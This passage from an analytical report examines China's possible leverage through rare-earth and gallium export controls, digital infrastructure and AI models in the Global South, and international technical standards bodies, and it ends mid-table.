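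Other countries might also fail to act together. Chinese goods and AI services would be cheap, and a country that refused them could fall behind neighbours that bought them. Each government might prefer that others bear the burden of resisting.

### From output to political control

A large share of world output does not automatically bring political control. In the late 1940s the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods, and until 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It still could not stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or the Communists from winning the Chinese civil war.

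With 60 per cent of world output, China could decide who bought the best machines and medicines, and many smaller states would give up a great deal to keep their access. But China still could not dictate terms to a country with a secure nuclear deterrent.

If China produced 99 per cent of world output, it could afford to fill the oceans with sensors and put hundreds of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. China might eventually overcome nuclear deterrence this way, if its lead lasted until those systems worked.

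China's economy is already several hundred times the size of North Korea's, and China accounts for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's trade. Yet North Korea tested six nuclear weapons between 2006 and 2017 despite Beijing's objections.

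## Export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals

China already has economic leverage that doesn't depend on leading in AI. It refines most of the world's rare earths (17 metals with similar chemistry) and nearly all of the world's gallium, and since 2023 it has restricted exports of both. Manufacturers need only small amounts of rare earths, but a factory that runs out of one may have to stop production.

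### What the minerals do

By value, about 95 per cent of rare earths go into permanent magnets. The strongest common type combines neodymium and praseodymium with iron and boron, and makers often add dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep working when hot. Electric cars, robots and drones use these magnets in their motors, and data centres use them in hard drives and cooling fans. Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate even more heat, which makes them useful in guided missiles.

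Yttrium, another rare earth, protects the machines that etch circuits into chips. These machines use plasma, an electrically charged gas that also wears away their insides. Without a coating that contains yttrium, the worn parts would shed particles that ruin chips. Yttrium also helps shield turbine blades from heat in jet engines and gas-fired power stations.

Chipmakers also need gallium and germanium, which are not rare earths. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in radar, radio equipment and efficient power supplies, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses.

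### Why refining is the chokepoint

According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the magnets, up from about half in 2005. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99 per cent of the capacity to separate heavy rare earths (which include dysprosium, terbium and yttrium), as reported by 王 (2026) in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha. China supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

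Many countries have rare-earth ore, but the metals are hard to separate because they occur together and react in almost the same way. A refinery dissolves the ore and passes it through a long series of solvent tanks, each of which separates the metals slightly more. The ore often contains radioactive thorium and uranium, which end up in the waste. It also yields a lot of cerium and lanthanum, which sell for little. A country that opens a mine may therefore still have to send its output to China for separation.

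The IEA estimates that refineries outside China cost from 20 to over 150 per cent more to build and about 50 per cent more to run. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for an important step in making heat-resistant magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

### From the 2010 dispute to the rules of 2025

In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with two of its coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. The New York Times then reported that China had blocked rare-earth shipments to Japan, but Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japanese traders complained of blocked cargoes, but the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later found no clear sign in Japanese import data that an embargo began after the collision. China had also cut its export quotas for all countries that July, so the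 cause of any shortage is hard to establish. Japan released the captain after just over two weeks, before a shortage could have closed many factories.

China announced its later controls publicly. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports, after the United States and its allies restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, along with antimony, which has military uses. Licensing gives officials more choice than a ban, because they can delay a single company's application or favour one country over another without announcing it.

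In April 2025, days after Donald Trump announced new tariffs on most countries, China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The seven include dysprosium, terbium, samarium and yttrium.

The rules of October 2025 went much further. China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) covered certain magnets, parts and chipmaking materials made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value. If a Japanese company sold a German carmaker a $500 motor whose magnet contained 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, the sale would need Beijing's permission. The threshold in American export rules is usually 25 per cent.

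China would normally refuse licences for foreign military use. It would decide case by case on exports for making or developing logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller and memory chips with at least 256 layers, or for the machines and materials used to make them. It would do the same with exports for AI research that has potential military uses. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* notes that these thresholds nearly match those in American controls on China. Beijing defended the rules by claiming that foreign companies had passed Chinese rare earths to military users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control*.

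China suspended the clauses on foreign-made goods before they were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. Nobody knows how well it could have enforced them. Chinese officials cannot inspect every motor exported from Japan to Germany, though they could refuse the next shipment to a company they suspected of cheating.

### Shortages, prices and the American response

The April rules sharply reduced exports of the controlled metals and magnets in April and May 2025, and some carmakers cut production or closed plants for a time. China then granted more licences and shipments recovered, but yttrium stayed scarce. In February 2026, two suppliers to American aerospace and chip companies were turning customers away, according to Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* (2026).

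By November 2026 yttrium cost about 125 times as much in Europe as in China, according to 聯合新聞網's *出口限制效應！大陸稀土境外價格狂飆 價差上看百倍*. Dysprosium cost 20 times as much outside China, gallium 12 times and terbium eight times. In the spring the IEA had found only about fivefold differences for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, so the price gaps widened during a trade truce that was supposed to improve supply.

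A rare-earth shortage would do far more damage than higher prices. The IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. But it estimates that the October rules, if China implemented them in full, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. How much of that production was actually lost would depend on how many licences China refused and what stocks companies held.

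Japan has suffered most. In January 2026, two months after Sanae Takaichi's remark about defending Taiwan, China tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses. In the first nine months of the year, China sold Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide, down from 887 tonnes in the same period of 2025. Japan bought some from other countries, but its total imports of the oxide still fell by about 70 per cent. According to the Guancha article, the chipmaker Kioxia and the jet-engine supplier IHI said in the autumn that the shortage had not yet affected their production. Stocks held by traders and parts makers can delay the effects of a shortage for months.

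China also won concessions from Washington with its October rules. Trump first threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on sales of critical software to China. After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of the month, he cut the average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) adds that the United States reportedly delayed a rule that would have extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Trump still refused to sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the most advanced at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*.

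### What happened in November 2026

China had suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. The day before they were due to return, it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports. On 24 November it also extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January.

These extensions gave buyers little new supply. China never suspended the April 2025 licensing rules, which cover yttrium and dysprosium, and it still bans sales of gallium and germanium to American military users. Kern (2026) argues in *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* that China gave up little with the first extension, since the October rules were already frozen.

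China's leverage also did not prevent new American measures. The day after the second extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A UBS analyst notes in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) that Washington was also tightening limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in overseas data centres.

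### How long the leverage would last

Stockpiles are the quickest protection, and they are cheap if governments fill them before a crisis. The IEA estimates that maintaining a year's supply of magnet rare earths for countries outside China would cost about $200 million a year.

Manufacturers can also use smaller amounts of rare earths. After 2010, Japan's government and companies worked together to cut rare-earth use, and Japanese demand is now 30 per cent lower. Some cars use motors without rare-earth magnets, but an engine maker cannot easily replace the yttrium in a turbine coating, because it would have to test and certify the new coating.

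New supply takes the longest to develop. Gleason (2026), in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*, expects the United States to rely on China well into the 2030s, although Trump said in November that it would catch up within ten months. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028. In France, Solvay has signed a contract for Brazilian material containing yttrium, but shipments will not start until about 2028. A demonstration plant in Colorado delivered its first yttrium oxide in November 2026, but only as samples for one customer.

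Replacing Chinese supplies of magnets will probably take longer than replacing those of yttrium. By 2035, existing sites outside China and their planned expansions would meet about half of demand outside China for mined magnet rare earths, a quarter for refined metals and less than a fifth for magnets. The IEA estimates that about $60 billion of investment over ten years could close these gaps.

The table uses invented numbers to show how a complete cut-off might affect a country that needs 100 units of a mineral each year and buys 90 of them from China. The country starts with a stockpile of 90 units, gradually reduces its needs by 30 per cent, and gains 15 units of new supply each year from the third year.

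| Year | Need | Supply from elsewhere | Taken from stockpile | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 70 | 55 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

China's leverage would peak in the second year and disappear by the sixth. Doubling the stockpile would cover the second year as well and reduce the third year's shortage to 45. If refineries took longer to build, the shortage would last longer.

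But China can prolong its leverage by easing the controls. Prices abroad would fall, and new refineries might go bankrupt before they could compete. This happened after the 2010 dispute, when rare-earth prices soared and then collapsed. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, filed for bankruptcy in 2015. S&P Global reports that experts believe the billions of dollars the US government has now invested face a similar risk.

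To prevent a repeat, the Pentagon has guaranteed MP Materials, the mine's current owner, at least $110 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. If the market price falls to $80, the government pays the remaining $30 per kilogram. MP Materials received $8.1 million in such payments in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). From January 2027 the Pentagon will also stop buying magnets that contain Chinese material, which gives other producers a reliable customer.

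Smuggling weakens the controls too. Chinese media estimated that smugglers carried about a third of the rare earths that left the country in 2008. After the 2024 ban, American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico surged, which suggests that some Chinese antimony was reaching the United States through those countries. Smugglers also have a strong incentive to move yttrium oxide, which costs about $9,000 a tonne in China and more than $1.1 million in Europe. But that gap would be narrower if they were moving much of it, so China's enforcement seems to be working fairly well.

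The controls cost China little in lost mineral sales. The yttrium oxide it stopped selling to Japan was worth only about $8 million at Chinese prices. The controls could do more damage to China's other industries. Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku had planned to turn Chinese yttrium into protective coatings and sell them to Chinese makers of chip equipment, but in August 2026 it had no material to spare. China could also lose customers permanently once they had paid for another source.

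### Minerals against chips

The United States and its allies control advanced chips and the machines that make them, so each side can threaten the other. China's controls work faster. Carmakers stopped production within about two months, whereas a Chinese data centre keeps running on the chips it already has. China might well have more leverage in a dispute that lasted a few months.

In a ten-year contest, the chip controls are probably stronger than the mineral controls. Refining rare earths is dirty and expensive, but other countries did it for decades before China took over the industry. The IEA's $60 billion would pay for mines, refineries and magnet plants using mostly known methods. China raised about $47 billion in 2024 for the third round of its state chip fund alone, and it still could not make the best AI chips in large numbers.

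A Chinese mineral cut-off could also slow American AI by depriving chip factories of yttrium. Because these factories need so little of it, governments could give them priority over other users.

### What an AI lead could add

AI could help Chinese chemists find cheaper ways to separate metals or design better magnets, which could keep foreign refineries uncompetitive. It could also help other countries escape dependence on China, because a magnet without dysprosium would be worth more to Japan than to China. Results so far are limited. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals, but two materials scientists who examined a sample found little evidence of compounds that were both new and useful. Even a good design would need years of testing before engineers put it in an aircraft.

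Supply-chain targeting might produce results sooner. Chinese officials learn from licence applications who buys a mineral and why. AI could combine this information with customs records, company reports and stolen files to find the supplier whose failure would stop production of a particular missile. Beijing could then delay one licence rather than threaten a whole country, which might provoke less resistance. This is speculation, and even good software could not count stocks that nobody reports. Kern quotes an Argus analyst who says traders sometimes discover 100 tonnes in a warehouse. Other governments could also use AI to find the same weak points and stockpile the right parts.

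If an AI lead set off an industrial boom, minerals would become much more valuable. A country that tried to build hundreds of millions of robots would need vast numbers of rare-earth magnets. If China supplied only its own factories, its rivals might fall far behind before they had enough refineries. China's opportunity to do this would shrink with every year its rivals had to prepare.

### A complete cut-off

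China could use its leverage most fully in a war over Taiwan. The economist Alessandro Rebucci notes in The National's *A test of metal* (2026) that American arms makers already need rare earths to replace the munitions US forces used in the war with Iran. A total export ban could slow missile and aircraft production for several years, which might affect the outcome of a long war. It would have much less effect on a short war, because American forces would fight mainly with weapons they already had.

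China could therefore use its control of minerals to gain time and win concessions on tariffs or export rules. As with Taiwan's chips, China could hardly force the United States to give up anything vital, because American leaders would have strong reasons to accept a few years of shortages while they built refineries. The most exposed countries are also among those best able to find substitutes. The IEA estimates that the United States and Europe could each lose more than $1.5 trillion a year under the full October rules, about 25 times the cost of building a rare-earth industry outside China.

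## Digital dependence in the Global South

Most countries in the Global South have few magnet or jet-engine factories that a Chinese mineral ban could close, but many rely on Chinese companies for phone networks, government data centres and, increasingly, AI models. If this reliance gave Beijing political control, China could gain power on several continents without using military force.

### The Digital Silk Road

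China announced the Digital Silk Road in 2015 as the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building roads, ports and power stations abroad. *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), a CNAS study, calls the Digital Silk Road "state enabled" rather than "state directed". Only 16 countries signed agreements under that name, none since 2020. Yet by 2022 Chinese technology and telecoms companies had projects or investments in at least 165 countries.

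Some projects are clearly state programmes. The Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank, offered Ghana $200 million in credit for 8,400 surveillance cameras, two data centres and software to analyse the video. Its loans typically require the borrower to buy at least half the goods from Chinese suppliers. But only about 10 per cent of Digital Silk Road projects received direct state-backed loans between 2015 and 2022. Other adoption of Chinese technology is an ordinary commercial choice, as when a Nigerian buys a Chinese phone or a start-up downloads a free Chinese model.

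Subsidies inside China blur this distinction. Huawei, the largest maker of telecoms equipment, reportedly received $75 billion in government support between 2008 and 2018. Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE have sometimes bid at least 30 per cent less than Western companies.

Chilukuri and Scanlon's figures show how much China's position varies from one technology to another. The figures cover the whole world, including China's large home market.

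| Technology | Chinese companies | Main competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Huawei 31%, ZTE 11% | Nokia 15%, Ericsson 13% |
| Surveillance cameras | Hikvision and Dahua 60% | Many smaller makers |
| Cloud services | Alibaba and Tencent 6% | Amazon, Microsoft and Google over 60% |
| Chatbot downloads by July 2025 | DeepSeek 125 million | ChatGPT 910 million |

China's share of telecoms is higher in Africa. *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* (Akwagyiram, 2026) repeats a common but rough estimate that Huawei built around 70 per cent of the continent's 4G networks. Kenya's mobile payment system, M-Pesa, also runs on Huawei technology.

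Recent totals for Chinese investment in Africa are a poor measure of digital projects. bne IntelliNews' *Chinese BRI investment announcements in Africa rise 254% y/y in H1* (2026) reports a record $33.5 billion for the first half of 2026, but this is the amount announced, not the amount spent. Semafor's *Chinese investments in Africa soar to $34 billion so far this year* (2026) shows that an Ethiopian energy project and an Egyptian steel mill made up more than 70 per cent of the total.

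### From a cheap sale to a political threat

Chinese suppliers win contracts by offering low prices or easy loans. Competitors then find it harder to win the buyer back, because companies like Huawei sell networks, data centres, software and maintenance as a package. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026) explains that a customer who buys one part has a reason to buy the others from the same supplier, so that everything works together. In Brazil, several towns signed up for running costs they could not afford. Their Chinese suppliers usually kept the basic price the same and added services, such as flood monitoring, that made the towns more dependent on them.

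The buyer also needs software updates, spare parts and trained staff, and Akwagyiram warns that African governments will rely on a few companies for all of them. Li (2026) reports in *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* that Chinese companies built much of Zambia's main digital infrastructure over nearly two decades, at first with Chinese state loans.

Suppliers may also gain access to data. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years, which China denied. The following year The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei also denied. If the Journal's report was right, the data strengthened both governments against their critics and gave them a reason to keep buying from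 Huawei.

There is no public evidence that Beijing has shut down a customer's network, or openly threatened to, to win a political concession. The best-known scare involved Starlink, Elon Musk's American satellite internet service. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned it off. He added that he would never do so, but Chilukuri and Scanlon say the episode alarmed other governments.

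In one reported case, China used the prospect of a trade agreement to push a technology sale. A recording from 2019 suggested that China's ambassador had told the Faroe Islands they would get a trade agreement only if Huawei won a 5G contract. The Chinese embassy denied this.

Beijing might make threats in private, and a government might avoid offending China even without being threatened. But a shutdown would also harm China, because every other customer would learn that it could happen to them. Much of the equipment would keep running for a while, since local operators control it day to day. Problems would build gradually as parts failed and security flaws went unfixed.

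### Who uses Chinese AI

The best country estimates of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek's market share come from Microsoft, which competes with Chinese AI companies. In late 2025, the share was 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 49 per cent in Cuba, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* gives 43 per cent for Russia. These countries restrict American services or cannot get them, so their figures partly reflect a lack of choice. Microsoft also found that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. One reason is that it is the default chatbot on many Chinese phones.

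Developers have turned to Chinese models faster than the general public has. The Chinese share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to some 400 models, rose from less than a quarter in 2025 to about half in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026). *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that among open-weight models, the Chinese share rose from 2.8 to over 70 per cent in 14 months. OpenRouter users compare models and prices, so these figures probably overstate China's share of the whole market.

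For individual countries in the Global South, the evidence is mostly anecdotal:

- In Uganda, the makers of Sunflower, which gives farmers weather forecasts and advice in more than 30 local languages, chose Alibaba's Qwen because it understood those languages better than models from Meta and Google, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026).
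- In Kenya, a developer adapted a Chinese model to search about a million legal documents. He told reporters that it cost about $25,000 and that an American commercial model might have cost over $1 million (张 (2026), in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐*).
- In Nigeria, the insurance technology company Curacel uses a Chinese model for routine work and Western ones for difficult reasoning, according to 聯合新聞網's *低成本、開放權重成優勢 非洲企業加速採用大陸AI模型*.
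- In Indonesia, developers think Claude is better but "will always pick the cheapest one", a Jakarta researcher says in The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026).

### Local models and hosted services

All these developers could choose open-weight models. Once they have downloaded a copy, Beijing cannot switch it off as it could a hosted service, and the supplier cannot raise its price. A bank can also train its copy further on customer records without sending them to anyone. Some African developers compare using American models to renting a house and using Chinese models to owning one.

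Running a model locally still requires chips. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they fill 1,600 gigabytes of memory. Just loading the model would take at least 12 high-end Nvidia chips with 141 gigabytes each. Google's open-weight Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, would fit on one.

A country that downloads a large Chinese model may depend on American chips to run it. In 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but then retracted the statement, and the government disowned the project. Users without enough chips will probably rent access to hosted models instead. Huawei began offering hosted Chinese models in South Africa in May 2026, which could create more dependence than offering the same models as free downloads.

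### Whether economic ties change foreign policy

Research on trade and loans offers some evidence of what digital dependence might do. *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2013) studied China's trade with African and Latin American countries from 1992 to 2006 and those countries' votes in the UN General Assembly. The more a country traded with China, the more likely it was to vote as China did.

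It is hard to tell whether trade causes this agreement. Governments that already agree with China may trade with it more, and a new government may change both a country's trade and its votes. The study's data also end nine years before the Digital Silk Road began.

Later studies reached different conclusions. Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached?*, found that China's commercial aid, the main kind it gives, brought recipients closer to its foreign policy, but only under certain conditions. *Chinese Official Lending and Bilateral Political Alignment* examined African votes and Chinese loans from 2000 to 2020 and found that more lending slightly reduced support for China. To separate cause from coincidence, it predicted lending from how much each country owed China relative to the size of its economy. This method is imperfect because a country may have built up that debt through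 an old friendship with China.

Debt can also push governments away from China. *Shifting political influence*, a paper from the research group AidData, argues that countries in a debt crisis move towards Western positions because they hope for Western aid, and Western lenders won't help if China refuses to accept similar losses.

The Belt and Road Initiative as a whole seems to have changed UN voting little. *Blame It on China?* (2025), which has not yet been peer reviewed, found that countries moved towards China only briefly after the initiative began in 2013. Countries in the initiative stayed closer to China than others did but did not keep moving towards it. Strüver found that countries with political systems like China's tend to vote with it, which could explain some of the apparent influence of trade.

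Economic ties probably make some governments a little more willing to support China on matters they don't care much about, and that support can still be useful. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a report on abuses in Xinjiang. Most of the votes against the debate came from Africa and Asia. China has also persuaded many countries to stop recognising Taiwan. Costa Rica did so in 2007 and received a $100 million football stadium, which The Journalist's Resource describes as a reward. *Balancing Between Powers*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that trade ties influence general diplomacy but matter less when a country is under strategic pressure.

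### Kenya's search for suppliers

Kenya shows how a government can depend on Chinese technology and still bargain with others. A $200 million loan from the Export-Import Bank of China helped pay for a national cloud facility, a government network and a public safety centre. Huawei built the data centre at Konza, a planned technology city south-east of Nairobi, and it now provides computing for the government.

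Huawei claimed that its "Safe City" cameras had cut crime by nearly half in 2015 in the areas where it had installed them. But Kenyan police recorded a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa.

In May 2024, during a state visit to Washington, President William Ruto announced an alternative, a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre that Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 would build at Olkaria. The companies first asked for 60 megawatts but later wanted 1,000, about a third of Kenya's installed capacity, according to iAfrica's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*. Ruto said he would have to "shut down half the country" to supply the data centre (Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*).

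Money was the other obstacle. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Microsoft and G42 asked Kenya to commit to buying a set amount of computing every year, and that talks broke down when the government would not promise enough. A Kenyan envoy said the project was still on, but by September 2026 the data center had not been built.

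Kenya continued to look for other providers. In 2026 the authority that runs Konza signed an agreement with Amazon to install cloud equipment on the same site as Huawei's data centre. iAfrica's *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement* notes that this is ordinary cloud hardware, which cannot do the work of a large AI data centre. A Greek company has proposed a $1.5 billion data centre in Mombasa with its own power supply, and a subsidiary of the telecoms company Airtel is building a smaller one near Nairobi.

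So far, Kenya's use of Huawei equipment has not made it a Chinese ally. In February 2022, Kenya voted in the UN Security Council to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while China abstained. In 2024, the United States named Kenya a major non-NATO ally, a status that gives it easier access to American weapons and military training.

American technology companies have influence in Kenya too. Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) found at least 12 meetings, agreements and other dealings between the government and Microsoft, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Starlink since 2023, many with undisclosed terms. In December 2024 President Ruto said that Sama, which had moderated Facebook posts for Meta, had approached him about lawsuits from its workers, and that "we have changed the law". The change was still before parliament at the time, and the National Assembly passed it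 in August 2026.

### Affordable technology and a wider choice

Many African officials see Chinese technology as a way to get services their countries could not otherwise afford. Stephen Isaboke, a senior Kenyan official, praised the Chinese company FiberHome for bringing jobs, skills and connections to Kenya (KBC, *Kenya, China’s FiberHome deepen ties as digital superhighway push gathers pace*, 2026). FiberHome uses Kenyan companies to build its networks, so some of the skills stay in the country.

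Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa all name dependence on American technology companies as a risk in their draft AI strategies. A Chinese supplier can reduce that dependence by giving them an alternative. John Tanui, a senior Kenyan official, says African countries want to use both American and Chinese technology. *China and African Sovereignty* (2026) argues that African governments shape their own digital rules rather than simply accepting a Chinese model.

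The bargaining room of countries in the Global South depends on neither China nor the United States forcing them to choose between the two. A draft US State Department document suggested that countries joining China's new World AI Cooperation Organization could be kept out of Pax Silica, an American-led technology coalition. Small countries have less to bargain with than Kenya. If only Chinese companies want to serve a country, its government may have to take whatever terms China offers.

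### If the best AI were Chinese and available only as a service

A Chinese lead would create much more dependence if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models and only rented access to them. Beijing could then cut off access for a country's hospitals, banks and ministries within minutes. That threat would be only as strong as the Chinese service's advantage over the best alternative.

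| Yearly value of the best alternative | Loss in the first year | Loss in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 |

If American models were only six to nine months behind, most countries would probably be close to the situation in the first row. They could also go back to older open-weight models, which China could not withdraw. A country would be in the situation in the third row only if China had a very large lead or the United States refused to sell to that country. Switching could cost far more than 20 if a government had replaced many of its staff with a Chinese system and nobody remembered how to do the work.

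China would need enough chips to serve these customers. DeepSeek has already had to limit access to its model, reportedly because it lacked computing power. Scarcity might give Beijing subtler leverage, since it could offer friendly governments faster service without openly punishing anyone. But if China closed its models and rationed access, it would give up the low prices and freedom to adapt that attracted many developers.

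### What the support of poorer states could give China

The most valuable concession might be a military base across the Pacific or in the Atlantic. A government that relied on Chinese AI to run its tax system might find it harder to refuse China a base, though the United States could offer it AI, money or protection in return for refusing.

China could not count on the whole Global South either. India, its largest economy, banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly clash on the border with China. If most of the other governments followed Beijing, they could give it majorities in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on war and peace are not binding. The United States, Britain, France and Russia could each veto a resolution China wanted in the Security Council.

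Widespread support from poorer states would increase China's influence and could help its forces operate farther from home. It would not amount to global dominance, because none of these governments could make the United States, Russia or India accept Chinese terms on matters vital to those three countries.

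## Technical standards and communications networks

China might also gain influence over rich countries by writing the technical standards that their phones and computers follow, or by running the cables and satellites that connect them. A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. For example, a phone made in Shenzhen can connect to a network in Oslo because both follow the same standard.

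### How standards bodies decide

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 194 member states. It manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and its ITU-T branch writes telecoms standards. Governments and companies discuss proposals in ITU-T's study groups, which normally decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can block a proposal.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover most other industries. Their members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. An ISO draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

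Mobile phone specifications come from 3GPP, a partnership of standards organisations from Europe, Japan, the United States, China, India and South Korea. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) explains that the ITU sets the requirements for each new generation and 3GPP writes the detailed specifications. Companies take part through the partner organisations and submit most of the proposals. 3GPP works by consensus, but if members cannot agree, a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast to pass.

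None of these bodies can force anyone to use its standards. Companies follow the 5G specifications because a phone that ignored them would not connect. Standards become binding when a government writes them into law or a buyer writes them into a contract. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are supposed to base technical regulations on international standards. Developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy more often than others do, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. Chinese success at the ITU would therefore matter most in the Global South.

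Companies can earn money from standards through standard-essential patents, which cover techniques that anyone following the standard must use. The owner normally promises to license such a patent to everyone on fair and reasonable terms. Huawei said in 2021 that it would charge at most $2.50 for each 5G phone. If it collected that much on all of the roughly 1.2 billion smartphones sold each year, it would earn $3 billion, less than 0.02 per cent of China's output. It actually earned about $630 million from patent licences in 2024, while the American chip designer Qualcomm earned more than $5 billion. A company whose technique becomes the standard also already knows how to build it, and that head start may be worth more than the royalties.

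### New IP

China's most ambitious proposal was to redesign the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules for addressing data and sending it across the internet. Huawei, two state-owned telecoms companies and China's industry ministry submitted "New IP" to ITU-T in September 2019. *Internet Evolution Approaches at ITU-T* (Badran, 2022) describes a system with addresses for people, services and content as well as devices. Unlike today's protocol, it would also guarantee when data arrives, for uses such as remote surgery.

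Engineers objected that the new system would not work with the existing internet without costly gateways. The Internet Society (2020), which promotes an open internet, warned that the system could lead to several networks unable to communicate with one another. Critics also feared surveillance, because equipment along the route might reveal exactly who was doing what. Huawei confirmed that its design included a "shut-off protocol", but said a network under attack would use it to ask the attacker's network to stop sending traffic. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) points out that internet providers can already identify users and cut them off.

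Many objectors also thought the ITU was the wrong place to discuss the idea. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where governments have no votes, maintains the current protocol.

By July 2020 the proposal had a new name, "Future Vertical Communication Networks". That December, two ITU-T study groups considered whether to set up working groups on it. ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting (virtual, 18 December 2020)* (2020) records that one of them, with delegates from 34 countries, could not agree to create the working groups, consult the member states or even continue the discussion. Hogewoning's *Status update ITU discussions* (2021) lists all 27 EU states, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan among the opponents. ETNO, the association of European telecoms operators, also opposed the proposal. Its members might have had to replace equipment before recovering its cost.

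Similar ideas soon returned under other names. In March 2021 a study group received a proposal for a "polymorphic network" for 6G, the next generation of mobile technology, and Badran lists several more up to October 2022. But Huawei followed the ITU's procedures, and *Geopolitics of digital standards* argues that it was mainly seeking a head start in the market. The company seemed ready to compromise because it could not risk losing large markets to incompatible standards.

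### Facial recognition at the ITU

In 2019 China Telecom proposed an ITU standard for facial recognition in video surveillance. It would have specified how systems should store facial features and search for matches. One of its examples was tracking people who often appeared at certain places in a shopping mall. European critics said the proposal threatened human rights and that such questions should be settled by law. Several governments insisted on a stricter approval process, and the ITU study group dropped the proposal in April 2021.

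Less controversial proposals did better. *Geopolitics of digital standards* counted 33 surveillance-related items on ITU-T's agenda in 2017–2020, with editors from Chinese companies and universities. By November 2021, ITU-T had approved 15 of them and dropped only two. One approved standard describes searching large amounts of video for a person by face, clothing colour or body shape. The Axios article *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) argues that China wants standards to reflect how its products already work, which helps its companies sell them. But a police force could buy the same cameras without an ITU standard.

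### Counting posts and proposals

China's participation in standards bodies has grown quickly. The figures in the table come from Compass Lexecon's *China’s Evolution in International Standardization*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ISO committee secretariats held by China | 51 (2012) | 76 (2022) |
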